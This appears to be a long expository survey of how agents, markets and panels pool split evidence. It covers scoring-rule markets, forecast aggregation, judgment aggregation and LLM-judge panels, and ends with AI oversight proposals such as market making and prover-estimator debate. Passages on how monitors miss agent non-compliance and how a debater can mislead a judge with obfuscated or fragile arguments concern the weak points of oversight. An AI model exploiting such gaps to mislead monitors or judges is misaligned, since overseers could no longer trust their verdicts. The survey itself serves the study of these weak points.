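Agents who plan ahead also pool their information under a generic prior, at least in a scoring-rule market where nobody randomises. Ostrovsky leaves open what happens when agents randomise. Galanis and Mikhalishchev point out that such agents might start from a harmless prior and still drift towards beliefs at which they get stuck.

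Changing the question slightly helps less than changing the prior. In the connector example with a cost, both agents always expected $40. If the cost of sending type B to a customer who ordered type A rises from $60 to $66, the agents no longer get stuck under the old prior. But they get stuck at $40 again if the prior is about 18%, 28%, 18% and 36% for the four cases. Ostrovsky notes that a prior under which the agents get stuck also exists for any other target whose values are close to those in the two-coin problem.

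### Differences too small to use

These results assume that agents can report and read any difference, however small. If the coins land heads with probability 0.51, the reports are 0.49 and 0.51, and rounding to one decimal place turns both into 0.5.

If the probability of heads is 1/2 + δ, the two possible reports are 1/2 − δ and 1/2 + δ. Rounding to steps of size s makes them identical when δ is less than s/2, so each tenfold reduction in δ requires another decimal place to tell them apart.

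Random errors are more expensive to overcome. Suppose that Alice's reports have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of σ, and that Bob averages m of them to guess her coin. He guesses wrong with probability

Φ(−δ√m / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To be right 95% of the time, he needs about 2.7σ²/δ² reports. The table assumes that σ is five percentage points.

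| Chance of heads | Report with heads | Report with tails | Decimal places needed | Noisy reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 2 | 68 |
| 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.501 | 3 | about 6,800 |
| 0.5001 | 0.4999 | 0.5001 | 4 | about 676,000 |

Repetition helps only if the errors are independent. An agent that rounds will give the same rounded number every time, and if an agent tends to guess two points too high, averaging its guesses won't correct that.

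The errors matter even more for an outsider, who must work out both coins. An outsider who gets one noisy report from each agent and judges whether the coins differ is right about 96% of the time if the chance of heads is 0.6, but only about 51% of the time if it is 0.51. Errors of this size hardly matter when the question is whether at least one coin is heads, because each agent then reports either 1 or about 1/2.

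Even so, near-failures would be uncommon if each coin's chance of heads were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Rounding to one decimal place would then hide both coins in only about 1% of cases. So the objection still has force unless there is some reason to expect nearly balanced beliefs.

One reason is that the agents may not know the true frequencies, and their reports depend on what they believe. If 60% of orders and deliveries are type A but neither agent knows this, both may treat the types as equally likely and report 50%.

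Another is the number of agents. Suppose n agents each hold a coin that lands heads with probability q, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Each agent's report differs from 1/2 by

½ |1 − 2q|ⁿ⁻¹.

With q = 0.6, two agents report 0.4 or 0.6, but five agents report 0.4992 or 0.5008. With ten agents, the reports differ from 1/2 only in the seventh decimal place. None of these priors makes pooling fail exactly, but the reports become useless in practice as the number of agents grows.

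### Reading a report takes a shared prior

Bob can also misread Alice's report if he is wrong about her prior. Suppose she thinks his coin lands heads with probability 0.51, but he believes her prior is 0.49. When she has heads, she reports 0.49, which he takes to mean tails. When she has tails, he thinks she has heads. Either way, he becomes certain of the wrong answer. With her prior at 0.51, he misreads her if his estimate of it is more than one percentage point too low. If her prior were 0.6, his estimate would have to be more than ten points too low.

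Real people may draw no conclusion at all from someone's stated credence, not even a wrong one. A LessWrong reviewer of *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes hearing that someone's credence is now 70% and having no idea what follows from it. The reviewer concludes that people need to share their observations and analysis to reach agreement.

If the agents have different priors, they may also never agree. Galanis gives a condition that rules out a lasting, openly known disagreement whatever the priors, provided every agent gives every state some probability. The condition is that at least one agent would know if the target had its highest possible value, or would know if it had its lowest. For example, an oil expert may be unable to value a well but can tell when it is dry. The condition must hold once the agents have stopped learning from one another, because earlier announcements can change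 which values are still possible. The two-coin problem never meets it, since neither agent can recognise a match or a mismatch.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* replaces the shared prior with calibration conditions that agents must satisfy over many conversations, so its guarantees cover long sequences of questions, not single ones. Roughly, an agent is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. But calibration alone doesn't make a report informative, since with fair coins, an agent that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated.

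### Buying more evidence

Galanis and Mikhalishchev extend Ostrovsky's market by letting agents who are stuck pay for more evidence. Since separability depends on who knows what, they look for a guarantee that holds however the evidence is divided among the agents.

In Galanis and Mikhalishchev's model, a trader can buy a signal before each announcement. The cost is c × K, where K is higher for more informative signals and c sets the general price of information. The other traders see the announcement but not the signal. The target is safe at a given price of information unless, under some prior, everyone is stuck and every signal costs more than it would immediately earn any trader. They prove that if the target is safe, the market reaches its true value in every equilibrium. Otherwise, the market fails to reach it in some equilibrium for some prior.

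Their main example has four states.

| State | Target | Probability | Trader 1 knows it is | Trader 2 knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1 or 3 | 1 or 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/8 | 2 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3/8 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/8 | 2 or 4 | 1 or 4 |

Without extra evidence, both traders always expect 1.5. Suppose the state is 1 and trader 1 gets a signal that always appears in state 1 and appears half the time in the others. Trader 1 raises its probability for state 1 from 1/4 to 2/5 and lowers its estimate to 1.2. Trader 2 knows that the state is 1 or 4. In state 4, trader 1 would have known that the state was 2 or 4, and the signal would have left its estimate at 1.5. So trader 2 infers that the state is 1 and moves the estimate to 0. It profits from this without paying for a signal.

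The signal doesn't have to be accurate to help, but the trader's response to it must depend on what the trader already knew. Adding random noise to the estimate would reveal nothing, because the noise would be the same whatever trader 1 knew.

Galanis and Mikhalishchev then let the traders choose their signals, at a cost of c per unit of entropy reduction. If c is above 4.5, no trader buys a signal. Below 4.5, trader 2 starts buying when it knows that the state is 1 or 4. Its estimate then moves away from 1.5, so trader 1 can infer which pair of states trader 2 is considering and work out the true state. The market's accuracy therefore jumps to 100%, while a poll that averages the traders' first estimates improves only gradually as c falls.

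We can derive the 4.5 threshold from the effect of a weak signal. When trader 2 knows that the state is 1 or 4, the target is equally likely to be 0 or 3. A signal that moves the trader's belief from 1/2 to 1/2 ± ε reduces the expected squared error by 9ε² and the entropy by about 2ε² nats. The signal is worth acquiring only if 9ε² is more than 2cε², which means c must be less than 4.5.

When c is just below 4.5, though, the trader buys only a weak signal. At c = 4.499, the trader's estimate would move from 1.5 to about 1.46 or 1.54, and a market that rounded to one decimal place would still show 1.5. The sudden jump to full accuracy therefore also depends on traders reading small differences exactly.

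Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that if signals are cheap enough, a target with a different value in every state is safe however the evidence is divided among the agents. That covers almost all numerical targets, and for these it also answers Ostrovsky's question about agents who randomise. But it doesn't cover yes-or-no questions with more than two states, since some states must share an answer. If at least two states make the answer yes and at least two make it no, some division of the evidence leaves the question unsafe at any signal price above zero.

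The two-coin problem is one of these questions. Suppose the coins differ with probability 99.8%, the two mixed cases are equally likely, and so are the two matching cases. Both agents always report 99.8%. Even a perfect signal would reduce their expected squared error by only about 0.002, so they won't pay more than that for one. If signals become cheaper, the agents still won't buy them if the prior is close enough to certainty. These remaining failures are mild in one sense, because by the agents' own prior the consensus points to the wrong answer in only one of 500 cases.

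### Agents who are unsure of the probabilities

So far, every agent has had exact probabilities. *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2024) studies agents who consider a range of probabilities and judge each action by its worst expected result over that range. These agents, whom economists call *ambiguity averse*, can fail to pool their knowledge even on separable targets.

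For example, the 2016 referendum on whether Britain should leave the European Union had three possible outcomes: a vote to leave, a vote to remain, or cancellation. Trader 1 knows whether the referendum was cancelled, and trader 2 knows whether the country voted to remain. The question is whether it voted to leave. Since the answer is yes in only one outcome, the question is separable however the evidence is divided.

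Suppose the country voted to leave. With exact probabilities, trader 1 would report a number strictly between 0 and 1, from which trader 2 would infer that the referendum took place. Trader 2 already knows that the country didn't vote to remain, so it would move the estimate to 1.

Now suppose the traders think that the chance of a vote to leave could be anything from 0 to 1/3, with the other two outcomes equally likely, and that the market opens at 0. If trader 1 moves the estimate to y and its probability of a vote to leave is p, the quadratic rule gives it an expected payment of

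p² − (p − y)² = 2py − y².

Since p might be 0, the worst case is a loss of y². Trader 1 avoids this risk by repeating 0. It would also repeat 0 if the referendum had been cancelled, so Trader 2 learns nothing and repeats 0 to avoid the same risk. The market stays at 0, although the right answer is 1. This happens even if the range runs only from 0 to a tiny positive number. Any opening above 0 would have prevented this failure.

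The example needs a prior that assigns zero probability to a vote to leave, but the same failure can occur without one. Suppose three agents each hold a bit and want to know whether most of the bits are 1s, which is a threshold question. They know that the bits are independent and that each has the same probability of being 1, but think this probability could be anywhere from 29% to 71%. An agent with a 1 then puts the chance that the answer is yes between 50% and 92%, and an agent with a 0 puts it between 8% and 50%. Both ranges just include 50%, so if the market opens at 50%, every agent will repeat that number whatever the bits are.

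Galanis and colleagues show that an ambiguity-averse agent who cares only about its current payment repeats the previous estimate whenever that estimate is within its own range. They call a target *strongly separable* if no common set of priors would lead every agent to repeat the same number v, whatever it saw, while the target might not be v. A target is strongly separable if one agent always knows its value, as trader 1 does if the question is whether the referendum took place. A two-digit number is also strongly separable if one agent knows the tens digit and another knows the units digit, because the first agent's ranges for different tens digits don't overlap.

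They prove that strong separability is what ambiguity-averse agents need to pool their information under every common set of priors, and that a version of this result holds for agents who plan ahead. But if there are at least three states, no target with more than one possible value is strongly separable under every division of the evidence.

### A test with human traders

Galanis and colleagues tested the theory on 288 people in Paris in February 2019. Pairs of traders predicted the value of a stock over 12 rounds. They took turns changing the estimate and were paid under the quadratic rule. After each turn, there was a 95% chance of another. The stock's value depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of 90. Trader 1 learned whether the ball was blue, and trader 2 learned whether it was green. If the ball was red, neither knew its colour, but together they could work it out.

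Each of eight groups had 36 people, and the groups differed in three ways:

- Some traders knew that the urn held 30 balls of each colour. Others knew only a range for each colour, such as 0 to 30 red and 20 to 70 each of green and blue.
- The stock was worth 100 either only if the ball was red, which is separable, or if it was red or green, which is strongly separable because trader 1 always knew the answer.
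- The market opened at 0 or 50.

For the stock that paid only on red, in markets that opened at 0, the final estimate when the ball was red was typically 30 points too low with known proportions and 50 points too low with uncertain ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). For the strongly separable stock, uncertainty made no significant difference in any comparison.

These results fit the theory in direction but not in size. Ideal traders with known proportions should have made no error, while ambiguity-averse traders who cared only about their current payment should have been wrong by 100 points. Opening at 50 should have prevented the second group's error, but their median error on red was still 50 points, and changing the opening price made no significant difference there (p = 0.144). The experiment is therefore better evidence that uncertainty about the probabilities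 reduces accuracy than that the opening estimate is the cause. People also had trouble combining their clues even when they knew the probabilities exactly.

### When the exact theory is a fair guide

The guarantees can survive small imperfections. For example, Kong and Schoenebeck showed that when signals are independent given the outcome, agents who nearly agree have little information left to pool. The failures also extend beyond the exact special probabilities, because reports that barely vary with the evidence are almost as useless as reports that don't vary at all. To judge how close a group is to failure, we can compare the size of each agent's likely errors with how much its report would change if it had seen different evidence.

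Consider again the two monitors who always reported a 95% chance that an AI agent complied. Suppose there are only two possible instructions, and the first is given 60% of the time. The monitor who sees the instruction still reports 95%, but the monitor who sees the action now reports about 97% if the agent carried out the first instruction and 93% if it carried out the second. If the monitors exchange exact numbers and know the prior, the one who sees the instruction can infer the action and tell whether the agent complied. If they round to the nearest five points, both report 95% again. And if the reports from the monitor who sees the action are typically off by five points, the other monitor will learn very little from a single exchange, even though the prior is no longer a bad one.

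## What is lost when a panel votes, averages or trades?

Monitors who exchange exact numbers can often work out what the others saw, but on most panels each judge answers only once, and a fixed rule merges the answers. The merged answer can be wrong even on threshold questions, which repeated exchange always settles.

When Alice and Bob each held a 1 and had to say whether both bits were 1, their first reports averaged 1/2, although the answer was yes. The average can be further from the truth when there are more agents. Suppose an AI agent has five safety steps to complete, with an independent, even chance of completing each, and five monitors each check a different step. They must say whether the agent completed all five. If it did, each monitor sees that its own step was completed and gives a 1/16 chance that the other four were too. All five therefore report about 6%, which is also the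 average, and in a vote all five would say no. In a second round, after seeing these reports, all five would switch to 100%, because any monitor that had seen a skipped step would have reported 0.

Whoever merges the reports could make the same inference only if they knew the prior and who saw what. Otherwise, two reports of 1/2 are compatible with a pooled answer of 0, 1 or anything in between.

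### Merging forecasts without knowing what lies behind them

Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, studied a combiner who sees only the forecasts. They judge a rule f by its *regret*, which is its expected squared distance from the pooled answer in the worst situation that the combiner can't rule out:

regret(f) = max E[(f(p₁, …, pₙ) − pooled answer)²].

A combiner who ignores the forecasts and always says 1/2 has a regret of 1/4, where regret is the expected squared distance from the pooled answer. If any situation is possible, no rule can guarantee a lower regret. The two-coin problem proves this, because both forecasts are always 1/2 while the pooled answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so any number the rule returns has a regret of at least 1/4. No useful guarantee can therefore cover every way of splitting the evidence.

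Arieli and colleagues then looked at what a combiner can achieve with partial knowledge.

| What the combiner knows | Rule | Regret | Equivalent error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | always say 1/2 | 0.25 (best possible) | 50 |
| One of two experts knows everything the other does, and perhaps more | average | 0.0625 | 25 |
| The same | follow the more extreme forecast | at least 0.0714 | at least 27 |
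| The same | give confident forecasts more weight | 0.0225 (best possible) | 15 |
| Two experts have signals that are independent given the answer | apply Bayes' rule, using the average forecast as the prior | 0.0260 (no rule gets below 0.0225) | 16 |

Averaging does worst when one expert knows the answer and the other knows nothing, which puts the average 25 points off. The best rule for this case weights each forecast x by 1/(x(1 − x)), or by the square root of that weight when the two forecasts are more than 40 points apart.

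If the combiner doesn't know the prior, even a large number of independent experts can leave the answer undetermined. Suppose 15 of 20 judges report 75% and the other five report 25%. The table shows two situations, adapted from an example in the same paper, that could produce these reports. In both, the judges' signals are independent given the answer.

| | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
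| Prior probability of yes | 50% | 70% |
| Chance that a judge reports 75% if the answer is yes | 3/4 | 27/28 |
| Chance that a judge reports 75% if the answer is no | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Pooled answer from the 20 reports | 99.998% | 0.6% |

The combiner receives the same 20 numbers in both situations. In the second, a judge who reports 75% has barely moved from the prior of 70%, while a judge who reports 25% has seen strong evidence that the answer is no. The five judges who report 25% therefore outweigh the 15 who report 75%.

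By linking many situations of this kind, Arieli and colleagues prove that with n such experts, no rule has a regret below

1/4 − 3√(log n / n).

With enough experts, always saying 1/2 gives close to the best possible guarantee. The formula only becomes positive at about 1,000 experts, so it doesn't rule out good guarantees for small panels. A combiner who knows the prior avoids the problem, because the log-odds formula for independent signals then gives the pooled answer. A panel that grades many similar items could get a rough prior from a record of how often the answer turns out to be yes.

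### What substitutes guarantee

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, ask how much of the possible improvement over the prior a combiner can secure. They allow any numerical target and score an estimate by

1 − E[(pooled answer − estimate)²] / E[(pooled answer − prior estimate)²].

The score is 1 for the pooled answer and 0 for the prior estimate. For the two coins, no rule scores above 0.

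If the signals are substitutes, meaning that each is worth no more when added to a larger set of signals, then picking one of k experts at random scores at least 1/k. This condition alone can't guarantee more, because signals that satisfy it can still contain a parity problem. Suppose two experts both see a fair coin toss. If it lands heads, both learn the answer, and if it lands tails, each gets one of two fair bits whose parity is the answer. One expert's signal gives the answer half the time and both signals together always give it, so the second signal is worth as much as the first. But after tails both experts report 1/2, so the combiner scores only 1/2. Neyman and Roughgarden build the general case from *secret sharing*, a cryptographic method that splits a secret among people so that any r of them can recover it but any r − 1 learn nothing.

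They therefore use a stronger condition, *projective substitutes*. It requires that when any two groups of experts both learn one more expert's signal, the first group does not become worse at predicting what the second believes. The coins fail this test. At first, Alice can predict Bob's belief exactly, because it is always 1/2. Once Bob has also seen her coin, he knows the answer, and she can no longer predict his belief.

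| Experts | Random expert | Average | Upper limit for any rule without the prior | Average, moved away from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 56% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 27% | 31% |

The figures are guaranteed shares of the possible improvement, so a rule may do much better in a typical case. The rule in the last column requires the combiner to know the prior. It moves the experts' average away from the prior, which helps because each expert leaves out what only the others know. The recommended factor for multiplying the average's distance from the prior approaches √3, or about 1.7, for large panels. If growth is usually 3% and a large panel's average forecast is 4%, the combiner would forecast about 4.7%.

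The guaranteed share falls as experts join because it is measured against the pooled answer, which improves faster than the combiner's estimate. A panel of seven could be more accurate than a panel of two and still use a smaller share of what its members know.

Asking for more than a forecast can strengthen these guarantees. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, consider a target that is the sum of several independent numbers, each averaging zero. Each expert knows one number privately, and all of them know one shared number. Adding up the forecasts counts the shared number once per expert. But if the combiner asks one expert to predict another's forecast, the reply is the shared number, and the combiner can subtract the extra copies. The same question wouldn't help with the coins, because Alice would predict that Bob will report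 1/2, which the combiner already knew.

### Voting on the criteria or on the conclusion

Many AI judges use a rubric, or list of criteria, and give yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a response should pass only if it is accurate and follows the instructions, and three judges disagree about it.

| | Accurate? | Follows the instructions? | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
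| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The response passes if the panel votes on each criterion and then applies the rule, but fails if the panel votes on the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in court cases where a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

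With three criteria, majority votes on the criteria can contradict a unanimous verdict. Suppose each of three judges thinks the response fails a different criterion. All three reject the response, yet every criterion passes by two votes to one.

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When a group must judge two claims and whether both are true, no procedure can accept any set of consistent individual judgments, treat all members alike, treat all claims alike and always produce complete and consistent group judgments. A panel must therefore give up at least one of these conditions, usually by letting either the criteria or the conclusion take priority.

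Numerical scores have a similar problem. In an example from *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), a panel estimates linked economic quantities, including output per worker and the number of workers. Say three experts put output per worker at $50,000, $60,000 and $100,000, and the number of workers at 10 million, 5 million and 6 million. Their estimates of total output are $500 billion, $300 billion and $600 billion. Multiplying the median output per worker by the median number of workers gives $360 billion, but the median total is $500 billion.

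Which vote is more accurate depends on how often responses are good. Suppose each of three judges is right about each criterion 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent.

| Criteria that the response really meets | Panel is right if it votes by criterion | Panel is right if it votes on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 70% |
| One | 91% | 93% |
| Neither | 98.9% | 99.5% |

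Voting on the conclusion lets fewer bad responses through than voting by criterion, but it rejects more good ones. A panel that screens for rare but serious failures might reasonably prefer it. In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) compare the two procedures more generally and find that voting by criterion is always better if the group wants to be right for the right reasons. If only the final answer counts, voting by criterion is still better in most cases, but voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable.

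All three judges in this example saw the whole response. The choice of what to vote on matters much more when judges hold different evidence. In the connector problem, if the agents vote on whether the order and delivery match, both report 50%. If the criteria are "did the customer order type A?" and "did the warehouse send type A?", each agent can answer one with certainty, and a simple rule determines from the two answers whether the order and delivery match. Splitting the question helps here only because each agent saw the evidence for one of the criteria.

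### What a large electorate can decide

Voters can also agree in advance on how to turn what they see into votes, so a vote needn't express an honest opinion on the question. Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga (2021), in *Full Information Equivalence in Large Elections*, work out when such a plan would let a very large electorate choose the better option. In their model, all voters want the same thing, and each sees one signal, drawn independently from a distribution that depends on the true situation.

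In one of their examples, voters want to elect a candidate only if the candidate is moderate, but their signals indicate only whether the candidate leans left or right. Suppose the share of voters who see "left" is 10% for a candidate on the far right, 50% for a moderate and 90% for one on the far left. Let s be the chance that a voter who sees "left" votes for the candidate, and r the chance for a voter who sees "right". If a share θ of voters see "left", the candidate's expected vote share is

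θs + (1 − θ)r.

This is a straight line in θ, so the moderate's share is halfway between those of the two extreme candidates. If both extreme candidates would get less than half the vote, so would the moderate. Therefore, no choice of s and r can elect the moderate and defeat both of the others.

For two options, Barelli and colleagues prove that a successful plan exists if and only if a flat cut separates the signal distributions for which one option is better from those for which the other is. When such a plan exists, there is also one that no voter would gain by abandoning. The condition resembles the one for threshold questions, except that the cut separates proportions of signals across the electorate instead of combinations of bits. The result covers a large family of voting rules, including supermajorities and approval voting, so switching between them doesn't help.

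These failures are more robust than the false consensuses in repeated exchange, which usually require an exact balance of probabilities. When there are more kinds of signal than possible situations, a successful plan almost always exists. But Barelli and colleagues show that failure can survive small changes to the probabilities when there are many more situations than kinds of signal. In the candidate example, the straight line rules out success whatever the prior.

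The vote count can still contain the answer. If everyone who sees "left" votes for the candidate and nobody else does, the candidate gets about 10%, 50% or 90% of the vote. Anyone who knows this plan can recognize a moderate from the count, but not from who won. The same would apply if many monitors each read one of an AI system's replies, noted whether it was a refusal, and voted on whether the system refuses about as often as it should. An overseer should therefore keep the count as well as the verdict.

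### Panels of AI judges

Few if any published studies of language-model panels split the evidence between the judges. In the language-model benchmark *GIM* (2026), for example, five judges receive the same request for each response, and each rubric criterion is written so that its score doesn't depend on the others. Results from such panels mainly measure shared errors.

Those errors leave extra judges with little to add. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* drew on seven model families but didn't meaningfully outperform its best member. Established methods, such as weighting judges by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-judge juries from its five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge.

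Taking a majority vote over one judge's repeated verdicts can lower accuracy when the judge is usually wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports results for a model that judged single rubric criteria on coding tasks. On about 80% of criteria, the model was usually right, and a majority of seven verdicts was right 99.6% of the time. On the rest, it was usually wrong, and accuracy fell from 10.5% with one verdict to zero with a majority of nine.

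A vote can also discard something that only one judge notices, even when all of them could have seen it. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), models act as jurors and evaluate the reasoning of other models. When a majority vote merged their separate judgments, the panel caught only 38% to 63% of the relevant items (its recall). Precision was higher than when the panel kept every juror's claims or let the jurors deliberate. A majority vote suits a panel whose members raise many false alarms, but it is a poor way to collect problems that different members spot.

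Even the choice between a median and a mean can change the result. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, uses the median of three judges' scores. The median limits the influence of one unusually strict or lenient judge, even when that judge has noticed something the other two missed. On two of the rubric's dimensions, replacing the median with the mean would move more than half of the scores by over 0.05.

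Some systems score each criterion separately, which is closer to the rubric example above. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares judges that take one criterion at a time with judges that read the whole rubric before giving a verdict on each criterion. Its main runs use the first method, to stop a good impression on one criterion from raising the verdicts on others. But according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), judges that consider a detailed rubric as a whole do better on tasks where completeness matters, because splitting up the judgment can make it harder to see what is missing from the response.

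Separate verdicts still need a rule to combine them. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) turns a rubric into a graph that sets out, before the judge sees any response, how the criteria combine. A designer could check this graph to see whether the conclusion depends on a parity-like combination, but the graph doesn't show which judge holds the evidence for each criterion.

The work closest to the problem of split evidence uses another source to replace or check some of a panel's verdicts. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaces one judge's ballot with a signal that doesn't come from a language model. In a panel of five with equal votes, this can change the majority only when the judges split three to two, so a measure averaged over all cases can miss the benefit. Judges without reference material may all accept the same false claim, so *JuryProbe* (2026) checks the riskiest acceptances against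 evidence. Both designs bring in new evidence, but neither paper measures what a panel loses when each member holds a different part of the evidence.

### Markets for questions that are hard to check

Market-style proposals replace the fixed rule with a sequence of predictions. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) uses one model to predict a person's final opinion and another to supply arguments. *From Competition to Coordination* adapts the idea to pairs of language models. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that needs no outside source for the right answer.

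| Proposal | What participants pass on | What it assumes about private signals |
|---|---|---|
| *AI safety via market making* | arguments and predictions | nothing, if the arguments can contain the evidence |
| *From Competition to Coordination* | arguments and predictions | nothing, and its tests involve no private signals |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | probabilities only | a common prior, a different belief for each signal, and independence given the answer |

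In Hubinger's proposal, one model predicts what a person will think about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model, the adversary, writes an argument to move the person's opinion as far as possible from that prediction. The first model then predicts again given this argument, and the process repeats until the predictions stop changing. The first model acts like a market maker that sets a price, and the adversary like a trader that profits by moving it. After training, the developer keeps only the first model.

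If one argument has room for both coins, the adversary can state them and parity is no obstacle, but it could be one if each argument can reveal only one coin. Hubinger wants the adversary to care only about the effect of its next argument, partly because an adversary that planned ahead might release information in small pieces to collect more reward. But the first coin alone leaves the prediction at 1/2, so Hubinger's adversary gains nothing by revealing it, and the predictions could settle at 1/2. An adversary that planned ahead would reveal the first coin so that it could earn a reward by revealing the second.

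The person must also be able to reach the right conclusion from the arguments. One commenter on the proposal gives the example of adding N numbers when each argument can mention only two. The person would have to follow the whole calculation, so the number of arguments needed would grow in proportion to N.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, one model acts as both market maker and trader. The market maker gives a judgment with reasons and a probability, and the trader writes an argument to shift that probability. The process ends after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of one another. Compared with the first judgment, the average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 10, depending on the model family and benchmark. Because both roles start with the same question and training, these gains are evidence that criticism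 can improve an answer, but they don't show whether the market can pool separate evidence. The stopping rule could also end an exchange too early, since even ideal agents may repeat a number for several rounds before changing it.

The market that Srinivasan and colleagues propose passes on nothing but probabilities. Agents arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and add their own. After each report, the market ends with a fixed probability. The last few agents receive a flat fee. Each earlier agent's payment depends on how much closer it moved the market to the final report. If the previous report was q′, the agent reports q and the final report is r, the agent receives

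r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′)).

For example, an agent who moves the market from 0.5 to 0.7 receives about 0.25 if the final report is 0.9. The final agent has seen every earlier report as well as its own signal, so under the right conditions its belief can reasonably stand in for the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under those conditions.

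The two coins fail two of their conditions. The coins aren't independent given the answer, and both sides of Alice's coin lead to the same belief, whereas the market requires each signal to lead to a different one. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest treating two signals that lead to the same belief as one. That loses nothing when signals are independent given the answer, because the two signals are then equally strong evidence. For the coins, it would remove Alice's evidence from the model, which would then no longer show that the group could have known the answer.

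If someone ran this market on the two coins anyway, every agent would report 1/2, including the last. In an ordinary prediction market, the organiser could eventually compare the price with the outcome and, over many such questions, see that a price of 1/2 was no better than guessing. Here the organiser can compare the earlier reports only with the last one, which matches them exactly.

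## Which answers can a debate between AI systems recover?

In a debate, AI systems give arguments as well as answers, so they can state their evidence rather than just a probability. But a human judge has time to check only a small part of a long argument. How far the judge can trust the rest depends on how easily an error in one part would overturn the conclusion.

### How a debate narrows a claim down

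Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise powerful AI systems. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One system writes the code, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can quickly check which version is running without understanding the rest of the code.

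Alice is the system that defends the original claim, and Bob is its opponent. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims, with an agreed rule for combining the answers. Bob picks one sub-claim to contest, Alice splits it in turn, and they continue until the judge can check what is left. If Alice's original answer is wrong, at least one of her answers must be wrong at each level. If Bob always knows which one, he can lead the judge to a mistake.

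### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to find that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors. Alice divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. To identify a false sub-claim, Bob would have to factor the number, which no known method can do efficiently on an ordinary computer. If he guesses wrong, the judge will find no error. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it also arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

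In their own protocol, Bob only estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right. She earns a reward if Bob's estimates in the next round, or the judge's answer in the last round, show that he was wrong in the direction she named.

Suppose one of 100 sub-claims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she earns almost nothing.

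But Bob can use the same numbers against a correct argument. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob insists that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives the conclusion no chance of being true, although his estimate for each sub-claim is again off by only one percentage point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be *stable*. If each answer to a sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most

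ρ × ε,

however the errors depend on one another. The number ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is. In the example it is 100, because errors of 1% in each sub-claim are enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. They first defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made their main theorem incorrect, and fixed this in July 2026.

An honest Alice needs a stable argument to win, but Bob can defeat a false claim on average even when the argument for it is unstable. An overseer using this protocol would therefore tend to reject true claims that have only fragile arguments. Bob must also consider every combination of answers, and the bound on his computation grows as q × 2^(3q) for q sub-claims. That is about 10 billion when q is 10, so Alice can use only a few sub-claims at each level.

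Beth Barnes, who ran some of those earlier experiments, points out in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that stability rules out arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. The corrected definition allows such a proof but gives it a ρ equal to the number of steps. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

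### Picking a sub-claim at random

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues use the same measure of fragility in a simpler protocol:

1. Alice states her answer to the original claim.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims and answers each one. If the agreed rule does not turn these answers into the answer she is defending, she loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ for her answers. If it is above a limit set in advance, she loses.
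4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the calculation of ρ. Alice must now defend her answer to that sub-claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
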